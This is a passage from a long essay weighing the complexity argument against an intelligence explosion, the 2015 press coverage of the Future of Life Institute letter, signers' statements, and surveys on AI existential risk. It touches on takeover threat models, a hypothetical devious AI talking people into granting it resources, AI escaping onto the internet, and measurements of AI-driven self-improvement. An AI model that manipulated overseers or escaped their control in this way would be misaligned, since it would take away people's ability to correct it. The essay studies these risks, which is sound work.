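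The argument from NP-hard problems against an intelligence explosion assumes that designing a better AI also gets steeply harder. The writer Ramez Naam worked through this assumption with numbers in two blog posts, which *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes at length. Suppose that a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, that an AI works in proportion to its intelligence, and that the difficulty of building an AI rises with the square of the intelligence aimed at. An AI of intelligence x can then build one of intelligence 2√x in the same time. Successive generations have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, never passing 4, so there is no explosion. Naam found that almost any non-linear difficulty gave the same levelling off, if the AI gets no new hardware from outside.

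The example also shows how large the "significant jumps" that Dietterich and Horvitz concede could be. The process fizzles out, but it leaves a machine nearly four times as capable as the team that started it.

### Dietterich's own version of the argument

Dietterich explained himself more fully elsewhere in 2015, in an answer to the website Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think. In it, Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that an explosion would not happen by accident. Somebody would have to build a system that repeats four steps:

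1. It runs experiments on the world, since pure reasoning rarely extends knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics.
2. It discovers new "simplifying structures" that let it avoid exponential searches.
3. It uses these discoveries to design new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives those devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the steps themselves.

Computational complexity matters at step 2. Virtually all interesting inference problems are NP-hard, he wrote, so progress depends on finding some regularity that makes a particular kind of problem easier than the worst case. For example, a driver planning a route can ignore roads that start in the wrong direction. An intelligence explosion would require repeated discoveries of this kind.

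He did not expect researchers to run out of useful shortcuts, because few engineers or computer scientists, he said, would claim that their field had reached its limits. He considered the first and third steps feasible, and concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

This is much weaker than the sentence in the October essay, which seems to treat complexity as an obstacle in principle. Here, Dietterich accepted that an AI might overcome it repeatedly, and he relied on people to prevent the explosion at step 4. He wrote that nobody should grant autonomy to systems that they do not understand and cannot control, and he knew of no system that had given its own creations autonomy and resources. He also considered regulating research on step 3, but thought the rules would be hard to enforce.

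Dietterich replied to the objection that a devious system could talk people into giving it more resources. He said this made great science fiction, but that limiting a new system's resources was easy in practice and that engineers do it every day when they test things. This is a claim about how carefully people will behave, and no theorem about algorithms supports it. Someone who trusts companies and governments less than Dietterich did could accept his whole technical analysis and still be frightened.

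### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who also signed the 2015 letter, published a longer case against the intelligence explosion a few months after the essay. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected AI to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, and he thought that many of his colleagues did too. But he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially by improving itself.

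The last of Walsh's six arguments is computational complexity, and he put it much as Dietterich and Horvitz had. Exponential growth in performance cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and no amount of computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, such as predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Walsh qualified the argument by noting that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that cope with such problems in practice. But he maintained that these heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence would do badly at some problems.

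The other five arguments do not depend on complexity theory:

- A dog that thinks faster still will not play chess, so faster hardware alone does not bring intelligence.
- Human intelligence is one point on a long scale, and there is no reason why passing it should set off a runaway.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning.
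- Returns may diminish. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, an AI can improve itself forever without ever doubling its intelligence.
- Physical laws limit any machine, and intelligence may have limits of its own, possibly not far above ours.

Walsh called the distinction between doing a task and improving at it one of the strongest arguments, but did not say this of the argument from complexity. When he revised the paper, he dropped a claim that people use only a fraction of their brains but left the complexity passage unchanged. The following year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reached conclusions similar to Walsh's but gave more weight to the possibility that a singularity would happen.

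### The replies

The complexity argument has two main weaknesses, and Walsh had already partly conceded the first. Nobody knows how to solve an NP-hard problem quickly, exactly and in every case, but people and machines rarely need to do all three at once.

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With only 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, programs had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company.

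Littman wrote that people do not solve intractable problems either. "By and large, we cheat", he wrote, by building a cartoonish model of the world and reasoning about that. But a machine could still outperform people by using a better simplified model.

The other weakness is that danger does not require unlimited growth. In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the open question of whether all NP problems can be solved quickly, Aaronson (2017) pointed out that the limits of computation plausibly apply to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, he wrote, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

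Computer security shows how little a complexity barrier may protect anyone. Much encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and as far as anybody knows the mathematics is sound. Edward Snowden's leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency got around the encryption anyway. Gwern's essay lists some of the methods: intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stealing keys, tapping cables, and exploiting flaws in common software. An attacker who is cleverer or better equipped than the defender can succeed without solving the hard problem.

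Aaronson did not think that approximation always works. For many NP problems, theorists have proved that no fast method can get even reasonably close to the best answer unless fast exact methods also exist. Cryptography depends on some problems being hard in practice as well as in the worst case. He also suspected that people overrate their success with heuristics because they never attempt searches they know are hopeless. Presumably, no AI will be able to do everything we would very much like it to do.

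But the existence of some hard problems does not by itself justify scepticism about the intelligence explosion. Designing a better AI would have to be one of them, and so hard that approximate solutions are not worth having. Dietterich and Horvitz did not show this, and neither did Walsh or Littman. The complexity argument makes an unlimited explosion less plausible, but it does very little to settle whether AI could get far enough ahead of people to be dangerous.

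### AI research by AI, as of 2026

Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves, and that people had made every improvement using their own intelligence. That was a fair description of the field then, but it no longer is.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

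In another test, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

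These are a company's reports on its own product, and some are weaker than they look. In spring 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as without AI, though Anthropic expected the real figure to be somewhat lower.

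The company also wrote that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals and cannot yet design its own successor. In terms of Dietterich's four steps, AI systems now run experiments and help design algorithms, and agents hand hours of work to other agents. Such delegation is at least a supervised beginning of the step he considered dangerous. As of 2015, he had never seen a system take that step.

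Whether all this adds up to an explosion depends on how strong the feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that strength. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They called this a self-sustaining acceleration, and kept "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

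Their simplest model of AI improving AI has two feedback loops. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps to find the next improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of further improvement, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of algorithms on AI capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and c are both 0.5. If b is 0.8, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate falls as the algorithms get better. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up without any outside help. A modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can take the system from one pattern to the other.

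Cunningham and colleagues applied a version of this to real data, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of their own gains, they estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a 4-fold gain. So the feedback is already considerable but well short of the threshold. It also seems to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

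They called the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and both numbers could easily be wrong. The 9% rests on the kind of self-report that Anthropic itself thinks tends to be too high. In the other direction, the calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which pays for more computing power and so for further improvements in AI.

They leave complexity theory out of their calculation and discuss more ordinary obstacles: ideas get harder to find, AI may lack judgement about which research to pursue, and experiments need computing power that may be scarce. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a piece of software runs at 50% of the efficiency its chip allows, no intelligence can more than double its speed. This resembles Walsh's argument from diminishing returns, which has held up better than his argument from complexity.

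The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues listed the figures that would help most to settle these questions, including how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could measure all of these and feasibly publish them.

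## What signers told reporters in 2015

Signers' remarks in the newspapers are weaker evidence of what they believed than Dietterich and Horvitz's essay, because reporters chose the questions and decided which answers to print. But there are many more of these remarks, and they cover several signers besides Dietterich and Horvitz.

The sceptics whom reporters quoted were among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter. The copy in *AI Magazine* lists the early signers in the order they signed. Horvitz is third and Bart Selman fourth. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI startup Vicarious, are ninth and tenth, Yann LeCun is eleventh, Yoshua Bengio thirteenth and Oren Etzioni fifteenth. By the end of May, journalists and bloggers had cited all seven, nearly half of the first 15 signers, as doubting the fear of superintelligence.

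### The headlines

CNET's headline about protecting mankind from machines appeared the day after the letter. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was just as misleading, since the letter contains no pledge and its signers called for more research, not less. The BBC story itself was better and mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, but it closed with Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race. Hawking signed the letter, but his warning was otherwise unrelated to it.

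Tilli (2015) gave four more examples in the Slate article *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, including Live Science's "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn" and Wired's "AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". Mashable's headline named only Musk and Hawking.

Other outlets were more careful, at least in part. Most signers could have accepted AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but the agency attributed to the letter worries about losing control of AI that appear only in the attachment. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* stated in its text that the signers did not want to ban AI research.

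The reporters wrongly assumed that everyone who signed the letter shared the Institute's reasons. The mistake was understandable, because the Institute existed to head off risks that could wipe out humanity, as the BBC correctly reported, and it was natural to think its letter was about those risks. The Institute doesn't seem to have minded the coverage, because Galef's announcement lists the CNET, BBC and Live Science stories as sample coverage, next to Popular Science's attack on the first two.

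### What the organisers said they wanted

For that attack, published the week the letter came out, Popular Science interviewed people who had worked on the letter, which CNET and the BBC had not done. One was Viktoriya Krakovna, a signer and co-founder of the Institute who was then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. The coverage alarmed her because it was almost entirely about superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines.

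Selman had contributed to the letter and the priorities document. According to Popular Science, he said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising some near-term concerns. One was that a mortgage company's software might search an applicant's data so deeply that it broke privacy law. He also wanted research to ensure that systems with broad goals did not achieve them in some drastically unexpected way. Superintelligence was an angle one could worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

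His reasons were close to those in Dietterich and Horvitz's essay. He said that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood complexity and scaling better than newcomers, and that unlimited resources would not make a system exponentially more capable. He expected machines to match people at some things, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and thought the barriers there might be fundamental. He said studying runaway AI was a job for "a few people", who would start by defining the problem. He compared them to physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm as a pure research question.

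This does not contradict his talk to specialists in San Juan days earlier, but there he had stressed the field's acceleration more than the barriers. Someone who read only what he told the magazine would have thought him more dismissive than he was.

Popular Science's writer claimed, without giving a count, that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the "extreme minority". When Musk announced his $10 million gift, the writer added a correction, in which he wrote that he had underplayed the Institute's interest in taking immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

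He may have underplayed the Institute's interest, which would mean Krakovna and Selman had given him an incomplete picture of what the organisers wanted. Or he may have underestimated Musk, the Institute's largest donor, who would then have disagreed with them. Both are probably partly true, because the priorities document covers long-term control at length and Musk was much more frightened than Selman.

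### Horvitz and Gates

Horvitz's best-known remark first appeared in an online video marking his Feigenbaum Prize, an AAAI award for outstanding advances in AI research. BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported it on 28 January. He mentioned the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences, and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

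The claim that AI would not kill anyone was the BBC's wording, not Horvitz's. An earlier version of the headline, preserved in a reader's tweet (Prowse, 2015, *#mscedc BBC News*), was even blunter: "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". The BBC also did its own interview with Horvitz, in which he raised a worry about privacy. He said AI systems would be able to infer more and more about people by combining scraps of data, though AI might also help to limit the intrusion. For example, a service might promise its users that there was only a one in 10,000 chance that anyone would ever look at a given query.

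Right after his remark about control, Horvitz explained that he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. His forecast therefore depended on people taking precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he put the chance of losing control at 1% if researchers worked on the problem and at 20% if they ignored it. He could then honestly say that he did not think it would happen and still have a strong reason to sign a letter asking for the work.

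In a Microsoft blog post, he wrote that people would have to "remain vigilant" about potential risks and make sure that systems in high-stakes areas would behave safely even in unforeseen situations, which is roughly what robustness means. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*, a reprint from the Guardian's news service, included this passage. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* instead quoted an essay he had co-written, probably his January blog post with Dietterich, which placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Both quotations are accurate, but he would have seemed cautious to readers of the first article and dismissive to readers of the second.

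On the day of the BBC's story, Bill Gates took questions from the public on Reddit. Asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, he replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to do many jobs for people at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern, and he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

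The next day, Rawlinson (2015) presented the two men as opponents in the BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*. The contrast was newsworthy because Horvitz ran a laboratory at the company Gates had founded. But Horvitz had made a forecast and Gates had expressed a worry, and the two are compatible. A homeowner may be confident that the house will not burn down and still want a smoke alarm. The men differed in tone, and very likely in the odds they would have given, but neither gave any.

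Of the two, Gates was the one publicly worried about superintelligence, but he is not on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signers.

### LeCun, Bengio and the founders of Vicarious

Gates's answer prompted a second article, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer, Erik Sofge, had already interviewed LeCun, Bengio, George and Phoenix for a later print story, and he now published their answers almost in full. He wrote that he had chosen them for their work on machine learning, not for their known opinions. All four had signed the letter earlier that month.

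LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had the most dismissive tone of the four. He said that some people had asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards, and that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. He called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

He then defended part of Musk's case, saying that even if the risk of an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people had to think about it, design precautions and set guidelines. He pointed to the bioethics panels that had met before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time".

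The blogger Scott Alexander later quoted this passage to show that LeCun was more moderate than the press had made him look. It very probably comes from Sofge's article, because Sofge introduced Bengio as the researcher LeCun had just mentioned. If so, the article's main source called for precautions, even though the headline said that AI researchers knew better than Gates. LeCun's wording also closely resembles the phrase "very small and far in the future" in Dietterich and Horvitz's October essay.

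Sofge asked Bengio, who headed a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, whether AI research was inherently dangerous and whether superintelligence was inevitable. Sofge wrote that Bengio, responding to Musk's nuclear comparison, spoke about the present without ruling anything out for the future. In the print story, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in Popular Science's March issue, Bengio said people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public and might drive away investors and students. He also feared for researchers' safety, because some people believed the claims of extreme danger and "they might take people like us as targets".

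George told the magazine that the AI community was a long way from building anything that could concern the general public. He said researchers had an obligation to explain "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Musk had invested in George's company, Vicarious, and said he had done it to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a profit. He had also claimed that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to prevent bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet. Sofge asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent on this. He concluded from Phoenix's reply that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence.

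George and Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, had signed a letter in favour of research on making AI robust and beneficial. A company that builds early vision systems can do plenty of that research without thinking about superintelligence, so it would be unfair to call them hypocrites. But if they could sign the letter and then ignore superintelligence, a signature is weak evidence that the signer considered it urgent.

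### Etzioni, Russell and Tilli

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the popular dystopian picture of AI had a more basic problem than its timing. It "equates intelligence with autonomy", he wrote in words that circulated widely that spring. He thought people wrongly assumed that a smart computer would create its own goals and have its own will, when intelligence and free will were entirely different things.

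He was right that they are different, and films about robots often confuse them, but his opponents' argument depends little on that confusion. The robot vacuum cleaner in the priorities document has no will of its own and pursues its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. Stuart Russell, the first signer on the list, made this point in July in The New York Times' *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015). Discussing the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up everything else, he said the machine's problem is that it lacks "a background value structure". He said people misunderstood the danger if they thought only a conscious machine could be a threat.

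Etzioni could have replied that a machine without autonomy couldn't use up everything else because people decide what it has access to. Dietterich made much the same argument that year. This objection is better, but it depends on how careful people are rather than on what intelligence is.

Some of the letter's main authors and signers, including Russell, were worried. Cecilia Tilli, who collected the headlines for Slate, is a less famous example. She worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the Oxford Martin School's *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes her article as a discussion of the future risk of AI that refers to Bostrom's book and a report on automation and jobs. She remembered the letter as making stronger claims than it did, and also wrote that it warned AI could be "extremely damaging".

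But Tilli presented the headlines as a response to the letter that needed some balance. So a signer could dislike the coverage without being a sceptic. Krakovna took the long-term risk seriously and still found the coverage lopsided.

### How much the quotations are worth

Signers made fewer independent statements than the number of articles suggests. At least five stories, two from the BBC and one each from ITPro, the Guardian and Fortune, used Horvitz's sentence from the prize video. In the Fortune story, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman (2015) presented five people who thought the worries were overblown. One was an economist writing about jobs, and another was an ethicist whose passage on armed drones does not mention superintelligence. Of the five, only Horvitz is on the Institute's list of prominent signers.

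Sherman acknowledged that he had set out to present one side. Sofge's method was much better, since he chose people for their expertise and printed long answers. Even so, two of his four sources came from one small company, and the other two were leaders of the same branch of AI. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a later collection of such quotations, warns readers to expect its selection of speakers and remarks to be heavily skewed.

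The questions were also a problem, because reporters in 2015 mostly asked about the extreme version of the fear, which is easy to reject. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe can truthfully say that superintelligence is not inevitable and that there is no need to panic. None of the seven sceptics' answers includes a probability of disaster.

Researchers also had reasons to sound calm. Bengio cited concerns about investors, students and personal safety. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning that the field had lost funding when it failed to deliver what people expected. Fear of superintelligence is a kind of hype, because it assumes that AI is about to become enormously powerful. Researchers with these worries would want to reassure the public whatever they privately believed, so their reassurance is weaker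 evidence than it looks.

Russell claimed that the public statements understated the concern. He wrote that senior people who had never shown any worry in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". His account is second-hand, and he was trying to persuade his colleagues. He also received one of the research grants that Musk funded, so the worried side had interests of its own.

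There is good reason to think the sceptics were sincere. Horvitz had been saying similar things since 2009, including to fellow specialists, and he and Dietterich gave the same view at greater length in an essay they wrote themselves. The signers were calm, though probably somewhat less so than the interviews suggest. The interviews also record their opinions at only one moment. About a year later, in the comments on the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one of Bengio's doctoral students wrote that Bengio had already "moved on this issue".

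### Naam's list and Alexander's reply

In May 2015, the writer Ramez Naam gathered several of these quotations in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution. He noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and instead quoted Etzioni, Michael Littman, LeCun and Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience. Naam, who said he had managed AI researchers but was not one, argued that companies had little reason to build a self-driving car that had opinions and might ask for a raise, because nobody would want one.

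Alexander responded the same month in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that the press kept quoting the same few sceptics and offered his own list of ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Shane Legg of DeepMind expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought things would "get really crazy" sometime between 2025 and 2040. David McAllester, who had led the 2008–09 AAAI panel's group on long-term control, believed that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called this incredibly dangerous. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had told the San Juan conference that future AIs "will not be under our control".

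Alexander's list was a useful correction to the idea that no real expert was worried, but he set a loose standard for inclusion. Some people on it had made strong statements about the singularity or extreme risk, while others had only said that the subject was important and deserved further study. Horvitz and LeCun would also qualify by the second standard. The list included Hans Moravec, although he welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humanity.

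Half the researchers in each of the two groups are on the Institute's list of prominent signers. Of the four Naam quoted, Etzioni and LeCun are on it and Littman and Ng are not. Of Alexander's ten living researchers, Russell, Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan and Andrew Davison are on it. By this rough check, believers and sceptics were equally likely to be prominent signers, so in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, learning that somebody had signed would not change the odds that they were a believer.

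This is limited evidence, because both lists are small and hand-picked by their authors, and the missing names may be among the thousands of later signatures. Still, if the letter had been an alarm about superintelligence, the two halves would probably differ. Sutton's talk in San Juan was about as alarming as anything a signer told the press that year, and he is not on the list of prominent signers.

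Alexander also claimed that the two camps hardly disagreed. In his summary, both "skeptics" and "believers" thought that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and they differed only in which point they emphasised. He cited LeCun's call for precautions and an NPR interview in which Horvitz said he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity and considered even a small chance of such scenarios worth some time and effort. Alexander did not date the interview, which may be several years older than the letter, but it fits what Horvitz wrote in 2015.

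This is a mostly accurate description of what people recommended in 2015. Selman wanted "a few people" on the problem, which is nearly Alexander's phrase. But hiring a couple of bright people costs so little that almost anyone would agree to it. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and research would have a 10% chance of preventing it, as assumed earlier, paying two researchers a total of $500,000 is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is above one in 20,000. Both someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two should therefore agree.

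Those two people hold very different beliefs and would disagree as soon as anybody proposed something more expensive. On the same assumptions, the first should be willing to spend up to $10 million and the second up to $5 billion. The first would think it absurd to delay a useful product over the risk, while the second might insist on it. The camps looked alike in 2015 largely because nobody had yet asked them to give up much.

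Alexander wrote that they differed seriously about how quickly people needed to act, and that this depended on whether a "hard takeoff" was possible, meaning a jump in AI's abilities so fast that events get out of control before anyone can respond. Researchers can wait for the first signs of trouble and deal with them then if AI will improve gradually, but if it might not, they have to finish the work before any signs appear.

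LeCun was assuming gradual progress when he said there was quite a bit of time. Russell did not think anyone could count on gradual progress, and his favourite example was nuclear physics. He pointed out that Leo Szilárd had the idea for a chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy.

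## What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys avoid some of the weaknesses of the newspaper interviews because everyone answers the same questions, usually anonymously, and gives numbers rather than adjectives like LeCun's and Selman's. But none of the surveys below identifies signers of the 2015 letter, so they can only show what the wider field believed. The closest thing to a survey of the signers concerns a different letter, from 2023.

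### The 18% figure

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of people about the future of AI for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

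| Group | Invited | Replied | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |
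| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 18% |

The 18% is an average probability, as Müller and Bostrom stated under their results, but the press reported it as a share of respondents. In May 2015, *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (DaveS7, 2015), a post on the technology site Slashdot, quoted the Epoch Times as reporting that "a full 18 percent believe" a superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. Three days later, the security company Sophos rounded this up in the headline of *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015).

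An average of 18% could come from very different sets of answers. If all 170 people had answered 18%, none of them would expect a catastrophe. The average would also be 18% if 18 people in every hundred were certain of catastrophe and the rest gave it no chance. The real answers fall somewhere between these extremes, but the averages in the paper don't show where.

The Epoch Times made two more mistakes. Respondents had assumed only a machine that could do most people's jobs, a much lower threshold than superintelligence. The newspaper also described all 170 as leading experts. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only the 29 most-cited authors deserved that description, and that the largest group was people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences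 these people attended. The attendees made up 42% of respondents but, because they were also the most pessimistic, contributed about 60% of the total probability behind the 18%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%.

The most-cited authors are the best comparison for the 2015 letter's prominent signers. On average, they gave an 8% chance to existential catastrophe, 13% to an "on balance bad" outcome, and 60% to the two good outcomes combined. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 50% chance within 30 years. This is fairly close to what Dietterich wrote in 2015, that a sudden intelligence explosion is improbable but nobody can rule out superintelligence.

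Only 29 people answered, though, so a few of them could have determined the average. If three had answered 75% and the other 26 had answered zero, it would still be 8%. The people who declined may also have differed from those who replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from those who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, but only three responded. Two of the three were most-cited authors, and they expected human-level machines sooner than their colleagues did, but Müller and Bostrom rightly drew no firm conclusion from so few people.

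Researchers had disagreed about the risk of a machine takeover for decades. Müller and Bostrom cited a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie had published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

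Oren Etzioni, who had told the public in 2015 not to confuse intelligence with autonomy, thought Bostrom was relying on poor data. In March 2016 he sent the 193 Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers honoured for their work, a one-question survey asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". A quarter evidently answered "never", which leaves 7.5% for earlier dates. These percentages are consistent with 80 replies, or about 40% of the Fellows.

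Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published his results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Etzioni had not asked the Fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016) made this their main point in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same magazine. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale. Russell, who had signed the 2015 letter, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts were not worried.

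Dafoe and Russell objected that a catastrophic risk still deserves attention even if most experts expect it to be more than 25 years off. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They found his numbers entirely consistent with Bostrom's and did not dispute them. More than half of the most-cited authors had given dates beyond 25 years for even a 50% chance of human-level machines, and Bostrom thought the respondents to his survey had put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. Walsh also found the two polls similar, provided that Etzioni's question meant something like a 90% chance of human-level AI.

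Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. Russell's own answer shows that someone can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still be among the most worried people in the field. The same applies to the 2015 signers, because LeCun's "quite a bit of time" and Dietterich and Horvitz's "far in the future" are also remarks about dates. A distant date is a reason to be less hurried, but it is little evidence of how bad the outcome might be.

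But the poll does give some evidence about how worried the Fellows were. About a quarter of those who replied thought superintelligence would never arrive, so they can't have been worried about it.

Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case a little. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but that figure combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad". Lasting mass unemployment might count as "on balance bad" without being an existential risk.

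Etzioni's response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and said "time will tell" on the rest.

### Machine learning researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey that included the question Etzioni had left out. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Katja Grace ran it from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and has repeated it several times.

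Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again divided their probability among five long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. The other medians were 10% for bad, 20% for neutral, 25% for good and 20% for extremely good.

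At least half of the researchers put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more, yet the same researchers thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one. They also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) includes a chart with a separate column for each of 355 respondents, arranged roughly from the most hopeful to the least.

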